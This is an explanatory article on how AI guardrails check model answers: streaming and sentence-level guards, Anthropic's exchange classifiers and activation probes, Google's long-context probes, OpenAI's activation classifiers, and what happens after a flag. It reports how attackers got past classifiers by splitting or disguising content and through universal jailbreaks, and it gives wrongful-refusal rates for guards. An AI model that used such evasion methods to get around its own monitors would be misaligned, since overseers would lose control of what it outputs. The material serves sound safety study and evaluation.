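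Showing a guard the answer does not always reduce wrongful refusals. A second guard, YuFeng-XGuard, also wrongly refused less often when it was shown GPT-4o's answers, but its wrongful refusal rate rose from 10.6% to 12.9% with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An answer can add alarming words as well as reassuring ones. The test makers chose borderline prompts, so the rates should be far lower for ordinary traffic.

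### Waiting for the complete answer

An output check that waits for the last token can respond to a problem most thoroughly. In this mode, the Polish system Guard can have the model revise a faulty answer, then check the revision before sending it to the user. In a test of 1,600 prompts written by an independent ethics board, Guard as a whole was correct about 94% of the time, both on neutral prompts and on prompts meant to provoke it.

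Checking the whole answer before releasing it delays what the user sees. A model that generates 80 tokens a second takes 400 / 80 = 5 seconds to write a 400-token answer, and the user sees nothing for at least that long. If the system instead checks each sentence and releases it at once, the user sees a first sentence of 20 tokens after 20 / 80 = 0.25 seconds plus the time for the check. The table uses measured check times of 36 milliseconds for a guard that reads sentences and at most 9.5 milliseconds for one that reads tokens.

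| Unit of checking | Text the system holds back | Earliest moment the user can start reading |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 400 tokens | 5.04 seconds |
| Sentence | 20 tokens | 0.29 seconds |
| Token | 1 token | 0.02 seconds |

In every row, the answer is complete after about five seconds, but the user may spend that time reading or looking at a blank screen. The difference matters a great deal for a long report but hardly at all for a one-line answer. A product can also display the answer as the model writes it and check it at the end. That removes the wait, but the user may have read all 400 tokens before the check flags a problem.

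Checking an answer while it is being generated requires a guard model trained on partial text. An ordinary guard model works badly when run repeatedly on the growing text, because it was trained on finished answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SentGuard* on their own test set, which included the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The largest Qwen3Guard-Gen model wrongly flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point before they ended, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59%.

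### Checking token by token

The Qwen Team built a second version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, for this purpose. After each new token, a small added component called a classification head turns the guard's internal state into a judgement of "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", so the guard does not have to write out a verdict. The guard reads only the other model's text, so it can supervise a model whose internals are inaccessible.

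Its training teaches it to find the point where an answer becomes unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes how each harmful training answer is marked at the first token that makes the text unsafe. Tokens before the mark are labelled safe, and tokens from the mark onwards are labelled unsafe or controversial. Labelling every token of a harmful answer "unsafe" would teach the guard to treat openings such as "I" or "The" as signs of harm, although harmless answers begin with them just as often. However, the marks are expensive to produce, and a guard with a different vocabulary cannot reuse them because they refer to token positions.

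Checking an answer as it is generated is somewhat less accurate than checking it once it is complete. Averaged over six public datasets of labelled answers, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model reached an F1 score of 80.4 in strict mode, compared with 83.6 for the version that reads complete answers.

One reason is that a word can look dangerous until the next words arrive. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a guard may stop the text at "how to overdose" even though the passage is about preventing overdoses. The pharmacy's assistant would write sentences like that every day. On the researchers' borderline prompts, with answers from GPT-4o, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model wrongly refused 28.4% of cases, compared with 17.1% for the model of the same size that waited for the full text. The largest streaming model wrongly refused 11.4%, so size made up for much of the missing context.

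Frequent checking also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and suppose its errors are independent. Over a 400-token answer, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9%

With 20 sentence checks at the same error rate, it would be only 0.2%. Real errors are not independent, since a guard that misclassifies one token will often misclassify the next, so the total should grow more slowly. As a precaution, the system in Qwen3Guard-Stream acts only after two "unsafe" judgements in a row. This removes isolated errors but does little when the guard misclassifies a whole passage.

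### Checking sentence by sentence

Some guardrails check an answer one sentence at a time, because a sentence is long enough to have its own meaning and short enough that the wait is acceptable. When Guard streams an answer, it collects tokens until a sentence ends and forwards the sentence if it passes. SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory presented in June 2026, adds a guard model trained on unfinished answers and runs it at the same time as the chatbot. While the guard model checks the first sentence, the chatbot generates the second into a hidden buffer. The user sees each sentence only after the guard model has passed it.

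The overlap keeps the extra delay small. The team replayed recorded answers at different speeds, with an average of 160 tokens in 16 chunks and 36 milliseconds for each check. If generation paused for every check, the answer would finish 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds late. With the overlap, it finished 36 milliseconds late at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because the chatbot took longer to write the next chunk than the guard took to check the last one. At 320 tokens a second, the guard started to fall behind and the delay grew to about 100 milliseconds. These results come from simulations, and delays might be longer on a busy server.

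SentGuard is a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on StreamSafe, a dataset of 62,000 full and partial conversations. To build the dataset, the team generated potentially harmful requests, had language models write both safe and unsafe responses to them, and added conversations from a public safety collection. The team cut the responses at punctuation marks and took more samples around the first unsafe sentence, so that the data would include many examples from just before and just after a response became unsafe. They trained the guard first on complete conversations, then on both complete and partial ones.

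That second stage accounts for much of the result. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version of SentGuard trained only on complete conversations flagged 61% of harmful answers within their first two sentences. Adding partial conversations to the training data raised that to 89%.

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with other guards on StreamSafe and four public test sets. The table gives simple averages over all five.

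| Guard | Harmful answers flagged within two sentences | Safe answers wrongly flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (largest) | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (largest) | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1% | 11.5% |

SentGuard has an advantage on the StreamSafe test set because its training data came from the same process. With StreamSafe excluded, it still flags 91% of harmful answers early, compared with 78% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but its lead on false alarms almost disappears, at 8.1% against 8.5%. The evidence for earlier detection is therefore stronger, and the evidence for fewer false alarms is weak. On one of the public test sets, SentGuard wrongly flagged 15% of the safe answers.

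The measure of early detection is also flawed because it counts sentences from the start of the answer rather than from the point where the harm begins. If an answer turns harmful in its fifth sentence, a guard that flags the second gets full credit, even though the text was still harmless. SentGuard also reads the user's request, so some of its early flags may be guesses about what the answer will say next.

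Early flags save computation. Across the five test sets, SentGuard read between 5% and 27% of a harmful answer's tokens before first flagging it. Stopping there avoided generating an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the test set.

### Forecasting where the answer is going

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues at the company SB Intuitions presented in April 2026, makes such guesses on purpose. An answer that opens by announcing the first step in building a bomb contains no usable instruction yet. A guard trained to find a boundary may correctly call it safe. StreamGuard learns to estimate how harmful the finished answer will probably be:

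V(x, y₁…yₜ) = average of h over likely continuations

The context x and the harm score h are defined as in the input check's sum, but h can now take any value from 0 to 1, and the first t tokens of the answer are known. When t = 0, the formula gives the risk that an input check would ideally estimate. After the last token, only one answer is possible, so the average equals that answer's harm score.

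The team sampled continuations because no one can list them all. For each unfinished answer, four language models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote four continuations each. The largest Qwen3Guard-Gen model scored all 16 completed answers, and the average became the training target. If 12 of the 16 got a score of 1 and the rest 0, the target was 0.75. This step takes a lot of computation, but it happens only in training. In use, StreamGuard reads the text so far and produces one number per token. The training conversations came from four public collections. Because the targets are tied to stretches of text rather than token positions, the team could reuse them to train guards from other model families.

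The main test used 813 harmful answers published by the Qwen Team, each with its first harmful sentence marked. A flag counted as on time if it came before that sentence ended. Both guards had to give two "unsafe" judgements in a row.

| Result | StreamGuard (8 billion parameters) | Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion parameters, strict mode) |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
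| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. They wrongly flagged 4.5% and 4.6%, respectively, of harmless answers that share many words with dangerous ones. So the forecasts helped somewhat without causing more false alarms on that set.

The comparison supports few further conclusions. In 91% of the 813 answers, the first harmful sentence was the first sentence of the answer, so the test contains few answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, where forecasting should matter most. StreamGuard also learned from a Qwen model's scores, and the test came from the same developer, so it may have learned that developer's standard as well as any general skill. SentGuard's and StreamGuard's developers did not test each other's models, and their headline figures measure different things.

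Forecasts depend on which models supply the sampled continuations and how the developer combines the scores. Training StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average let it flag 95.1% of the harmful answers on time, but raised wrong flags from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the mildest score lowered wrong flags to 4.1% and timely flags to 82.5%. With continuations from a single small Qwen model, timely flags fell to 85.9%. If the supervised chatbot is more careful than any of the models that supplied the continuations, the guard will sometimes stop an answer that was about to turn into a warning.

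Wang and colleagues instead use a forecast to avoid stopping harmless answers. Their system, FreoStream, starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. When that model flags a token, a second copy with extra training writes a prediction of how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Adding the second step cut wrongful refusals on the borderline prompts from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. The chatbot continues while the second verdict is being written, so the user may see more of a harmful answer before it stops, unless the product holds the text back.

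### When the text is already on the screen

A token-level guard can decide on each token before the next one appears and still let users see harmful text, because it may need several more tokens to recognise the harm. Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision for these guards, while at 80 tokens a second a new token appears every 12.5 milliseconds. In the StreamGuard test, a flag that counted as on time could come at the last word of a harmful sentence. A sentence buffer hides that sentence if the guard flags it, but not the sentences the guard passed before the harm became clear.

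Kocoń and colleagues switch off automatic correction when Guard streams an answer, because the user may already have received the earlier sentences. Rewriting text mid-stream would require the user's app to remove text it had already displayed. Instead, Guard ends the answer at the first violation and sends a refusal message.

When users asked ChatGPT who David Mayer was, it stopped partway through its answer, deleted everything it had written and displayed the error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Ars Technica describes the filter as stopping the output before it reached the user. Both accounts can be true if the system displayed the words leading up to the name but held back the name itself.

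Deleting an answer helps only if the user has not yet read or copied it. If a 400-token answer appears at 80 tokens a second and is flagged after three seconds, 240 tokens are already on the screen. Deletion also draws attention. The name David Mayer was not particularly well known until ChatGPT started erasing its answers about him. Within days, people were publicly speculating about which David Mayer OpenAI had wanted to hide.

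## How do guardrails read a whole exchange and the model's internal activations?

An output check that reads only the answer cannot distinguish a harmless "Yes, take two tonight" about vitamin C from a dangerous one about warfarin when a pharmacy customer asks for advice. People who want restricted information can create the same ambiguity on purpose, and Anthropic redesigned its main safeguards against weapons misuse after testers did so. The new design reads the request and the answer together, along with the model's activations as it writes. Google and OpenAI now run checks on activations too.

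### Separate classifiers for input and output

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. They worried less about one leaked answer than about a strategy that keeps producing detailed, reliable ones, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

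The constitution is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. The chemical weapons version permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The team had these examples translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreak styles, and added harmless material from contractors to keep false positives down. When the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate a new training set.

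One classifier read the request. Another read the answer, without seeing the request, and gave a score after every token so that it could stop the answer midway. Training minimised a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is:

L = λ · L_text + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful, and y is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when pₜ is close to y and grows as they move apart. L_text is the usual next-token prediction loss, and λ sets its weight. All T tokens count equally, including the harmless opening of an answer that turns harmful later. Anthropic changed this equal weighting when it built its probes.

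To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten restricted questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant appeared to succeed because a software error released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical, so the team trained improved classifiers from a smaller Claude model. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. Sharma and colleagues reported that the classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that participants in a bug bounty programme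 found one universal jailbreak.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in further tests, attackers could get past the two classifiers by dividing or disguising harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but 49% with one trick and 32% with another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find tricks that preserve more of the model's ability.

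An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It first evaluates the request alone. As the model writes, the classifier reads new tokens in batches and evaluates each batch together with everything before it. The software stores the computations for earlier text so that the classifier does not have to repeat them for each batch.

The team took the type of classifier that had been reading requests, had it read the answer too, and removed the output classifier. This didn't require a new training method, but it increased the safeguards' compute by about 50%, because a larger model now read the answers as well.

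Anthropic again paid people to attack the system, this time to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a serious failure, or "high-risk vulnerability", when one attack got more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier also refused less production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding with Qwen3Guard that showing a guard the answer reduced both kinds of error.

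### Screening cheaply first

An exchange classifier on its own uses as much computation on a request for a soup recipe as on a question about nerve agents. A cascade reduces this by running a small classifier on every exchange and a large one only on the exchanges the small one flags. A mistaken flag from the small classifier sends the exchange to the large one instead of causing a refusal, so the operator can set the small classifier's threshold low.

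In Anthropic's cascade, the large classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the small one was about a third of its size. About 10% of traffic went to the large classifier. If reading an exchange with the large classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

Screening accounts for about 77% of that total. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from replacing the old classifier with the newer Haiku model, which cut costs threefold, rather than from the cascade.

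If the small classifier misses an attack, the large one never sees the exchange and cannot correct the error. The team therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks recorded in earlier internal tests. This is sensible, but it provides little evidence that the classifier would catch attacks unlike the recorded ones.

Participants in the bounty programme found 5 serious failures in 569,000 attempts, and no single attack got all eight questions answered in detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty figures therefore understate what better-equipped attackers can do.

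### How a probe reads activations

Screening made up most of the remaining computation, so Anthropic looked for a way to screen that required less. The guarded model already produces activations as it processes the text, and the software normally discards them once the model has used them. An activation probe screens the exchange by reading these activations before the software discards them.

Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

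zₜ = W · ψₜ + b
pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the activations from all the model's layers at token t, joined into one list. W holds one weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. The sum zₜ, called a logit, can be any number, and the function σ converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −4 gives 0.02.

Training the probe sets only W and b and leaves the guarded model's weights unchanged. Nothing the probe computes goes back into the model, so given the same random draws, the model generates the same tokens with or without the probe until the system acts on a flag and stops it.

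Anthropic's comparison of the probe's signal to gut intuition suggests more than the formula supports. Training finds a weighted sum that tends to be high for harmful exchanges, but that sum could partly reflect something simpler, such as technical talk about toxins. The probe did flag more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers it was tested against, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

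### Smoothing over 16 tokens

A single harmless token can produce a high logit by accident. In training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the logits across tokens makes the probability depend more on a sustained signal than on an isolated spike. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6. That one token alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average logit is −3.4, which gives about 3%. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the average is also 2, and the probability is 88%.

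In use, the software computes an exponential moving average, which combines the newest logit with the previous average so that older tokens gradually count for less. It stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits. In the team's tests, the probe performed worse with windows much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens.

### Why a harmless opening must not count against the probe

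Each exchange in the training data has a single label. This saves work, but a harmless opening can then be labelled "harmful" because of what follows it. For example, two answers may both begin "Warfarin affects how blood clots", but one may go on to explain how to avoid bleeding and the other how to poison someone. The Qwen Team avoids this problem by marking individual tokens.

If half of the answers that share an opening turn out harmful, a probe trained with equal weight on every token minimises its loss by giving that opening a 0.5 probability of harm. This is a reasonable forecast of how the answer will turn out, but a poor judgement of the words so far. A system that used it would either stop harmless answers early or need a threshold so high that it missed real harm.

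Anthropic instead gives more weight to the tokens where the probe's smoothed logit is highest:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))
wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every position s in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest logits. Anthropic set it to 1. A very large τ would make the weights nearly equal.

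For example, an exchange might have just three positions, with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 4. If the exchange ends harmfully, the probe has done well, because it scored the opening as harmless and the ending as harmful. If the exchange is harmless throughout, the probe has raised a confident false alarm at the end.

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
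| Harmless opening, harmful ending | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless throughout, false alarm at the end | 1.35 | 4.02 |

Equal weights penalise the good prediction twice as heavily as the false alarm. Anthropic's weights almost remove the penalty for calling the opening harmless and triple the penalty for the false alarm. These weights suit a streaming check, which ends the answer at the first flag. One confident mistake is enough to stop a harmless answer, while an exchange that becomes harmful needs a high score only once the harm appears.

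The team tested these choices on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked better than either alone. Reading every layer also helped, and with all three choices combined, about 1.4% of the attacks got through. The probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the Haiku classifier. However, the attacks were recorded beforehand, so none of the attackers had been trying to fool this probe.

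### What a probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost with Google's openly available Gemma models. For a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter:

2 × 4,000,000,000 = 8 billion operations per token

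The separate model uses about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe, even though four billion parameters is small for a language model. It has to process the text from the beginning, while the probe uses results that the guarded model has already computed. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, while adding almost no computation.

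### Combining the probe with a classifier

The final system uses the probe to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The classifier does not simply replace the probe's verdict. The system combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a discussion of toxin chemistry a logit of 1, and the classifier identifies it as a history lesson and gives it −3. The combined logit is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, on the harmless side of zero. If the classifier gave it −0.5 instead, the combined logit would be about 0.33, on the harmful side.

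Combining the probe with a text classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also let fewer attacks through than the two text classifiers together. The team chose the best mix for each pair on the same attacks it used to measure success, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. The bias is probably small for the pair with the probe, because an equal mix performed almost as well.

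Anthropic tried the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a new system scores live traffic without its verdicts taking effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Over 99% of the escalated exchanges therefore passed, and the only effect of escalating them would be the use of more computing power.

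Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the drop is only about a third when compared with a system with separate input and output classifiers that the team rebuilt for this study, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The two systems without a probe refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The reduction in computation is clearer, as the final system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the separate classifiers need. Anthropic puts its total computational overhead at roughly 1% when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

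### How far the red-teaming results support a ranking

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. That failure took 30 hours to find, and no attack got all eight questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table compares all four systems. The ranges in the last column are 95% intervals calculated from the raw counts, assuming attempts are independent.

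| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The ranges overlap too much to establish that the final system is the most robust of the four, though Cunningham and colleagues call it that because it has the lowest failure rate. If it were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. A second failure would have doubled the final system's rate to 10 per million, the highest of the three newer designs.

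Together, the three newer designs had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. This is moderate evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but the combined figures can't show which of the newer designs is best.

The conditions also changed between tests. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and paid relatively more for universal attacks. These changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand, which would count in favour of the final system. But one skilled person can account for several failures, so the attempts aren't independent and the true uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. The results do support the weaker conclusion that Anthropic cut the cost of its safeguards by more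 than 95% without any visible loss of robustness.

### Long inputs and Google's probes for Gemini

Long inputs posed a different problem for Google DeepMind's probes, which were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once, enough for several software projects, and a harmful request may be a few lines among them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of the attacks in short inputs and 99% in long ones.

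Averaging over so much text dilutes the signal. An attention probe is designed to avoid this by learning which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights still have to add up to 1. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each get 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they get 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in one of 900,000. The attention probe in Google's tests missed 88% of attacks in long inputs.

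Kramár and colleagues tried several ways around this. Their MultiMax design has a number of scoring rules, called heads, and takes the single highest score that each head gives to any token:

score = max over tokens of head 1 + max over tokens of head 2 + …

Harmless text cannot lower the maximum score, so a long input no longer hides an attack. But each extra token is another chance for an accidental high score. A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of those harmless inputs.

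As a compromise, a rolling-window probe takes attention-weighted averages over windows of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest. This reduces the effect of an isolated spike, much as Anthropic's 16-token smoothing does, and prevents distant text from diluting the signal. The team chose this probe for its further experiments.

It also used AlphaEvolve to search for designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an ordinary attention probe, tried about 2,500 probes, and arrived at solutions similar to MultiMax. The table shows how the main designs performed. The last column covers short attacks that another model had reworded to blend into a longer story.

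| Classifier | Attacks in long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
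| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long inputs also solved the length problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. The rolling-window and AlphaEvolve probes performed nearly as well, though they were trained only on short prompts.

None of the probes dealt well with reworded attacks. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to look for attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google's results show that an attack can get past a probe without any deliberate attempt to manipulate activations, even if activations are harder to manipulate than a model's output, as Anthropic argues.

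Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in that the probe decides clear cases at both ends itself and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide, though, and the team's combined measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A low overall score therefore mainly means that a system rarely raises false alarms for ordinary users.

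The research informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The published tests cover only inputs, including earlier turns of a conversation, so they don't show how well such probes would detect an answer that turns harmful while Gemini is writing it.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

In July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, but not to Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these classifiers monitor the model's activations while it generates an answer. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is in fact harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending the text.

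A pause suits a detector that is sensitive but unreliable. Suppose the classifier flags an answer to a chemistry student at the fortieth token, and the slower check then clears it. The student waits briefly and reads the rest, whereas a system that stopped at the first flag would have cut the answer off. The pause also keeps further text off the screen while the slower check runs. FreoStream doesn't provide this protection unless the product holds text back.

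OpenAI uses this pause for higher-risk cases. It also screens every conversation for biological, chemical and cyber risks with a cascade of topic classifiers and a safety reasoner. For Sol and Terra, some classifiers read activations and others read text. A flag from any one of them sends the content to the reasoner, which can block the answer. Because the classifiers detect subjects rather than attacks, they will also escalate plenty of legitimate biology content.

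On deliberately difficult test examples, the cascade caught 94.8% of the restricted biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the activation classifiers contributed. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, whereas a guard that reads text can be moved to a new chatbot unchanged.

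The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing reported at launch, often within hours. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers knew the exact wording of the policy and could see the classifiers' labels as they worked. OpenAI worked to fix the reported weaknesses, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

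OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the safeguards for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, build on those of GPT-5.6, and that it had also invested further in the model's training. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals come from training and leave fewer harmful answers for the classifiers to catch.

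## What happens when a guardrail flags a request?

The operator decides what the system does after a classifier flags a request, and the options range from adding a line of text beneath the answer to closing the user's account.

| Response | Effect on the answer | What the user usually notices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before generation | The model never writes one | A stock reply or an error |
| Stop midway | The answer ends early | A fragment, which the product may delete |
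| Redaction | Software removes or replaces some words | Gaps or placeholders |
| Warning | The answer stays the same, with a notice or helpline number beneath it | The notice |
| Routing | A different model writes the answer | A label, a change of style, or nothing |
| Silent alteration | The same model writes a different answer, usually a worse one | Nothing |
| Action against the account | None on this answer | Possibly a suspension, some time later |

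Redaction works when software can separate the harmful words from the rest. For example, the Polish system Guard replaces names and phone numbers with placeholders. Redaction would not work on instructions for making a poison. A warning leaves the content visible, so it suits only content the operator is willing to show.

Refusals can come from different parts of a system, and Anthropic explains to developers how to tell them apart. If the input fails a validation check, the developer's software receives an error code. If a classifier stops an answer while the model is writing it, the software receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". If the model itself declines, the software receives the refusal as ordinary text. The pharmacy's programmers could count classifier refusals automatically, but they would have to examine the answers to count the model's own refusals.

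When a guardrail stops a response midway, the developer receives the text written so far and no message explaining the refusal, according to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*. If a pharmacy's app displayed that text, a customer might read "You can give her two tablets" without the "only if" that was about to follow. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, advises developers to discard the partial text.

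### Action after the conversation

Some flags prompt action only after the user has read the answer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess many of its own conversations for signs of misuse. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude then writes a brief assessment that covers the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the software reuses saved results from when the model first processed the conversation.

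Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The comparison leaves out any misuse that both methods missed, so self-assessment could catch less than 78% of all misuse. At that false positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 flags, so reviewers need the priority score. The same model also gives the answer and assesses it, so a user who has misled the model about their purpose may mislead the assessment too.

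Users don't see these assessments, and a flag doesn't block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. But Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for investigation. To show why such monitoring is needed, Zhang and colleagues cite a case Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations.

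### Fallback on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

A developer can limit a model without refusing requests outright. In Claude's apps, when certain classifiers flag a request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, a less capable model answers it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a different treatment for each category.

| Classifier | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Charge for a block before any output |
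|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier model development | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 | Yes |
| Distillation | Blocks outright | Blocks outright | Yes |

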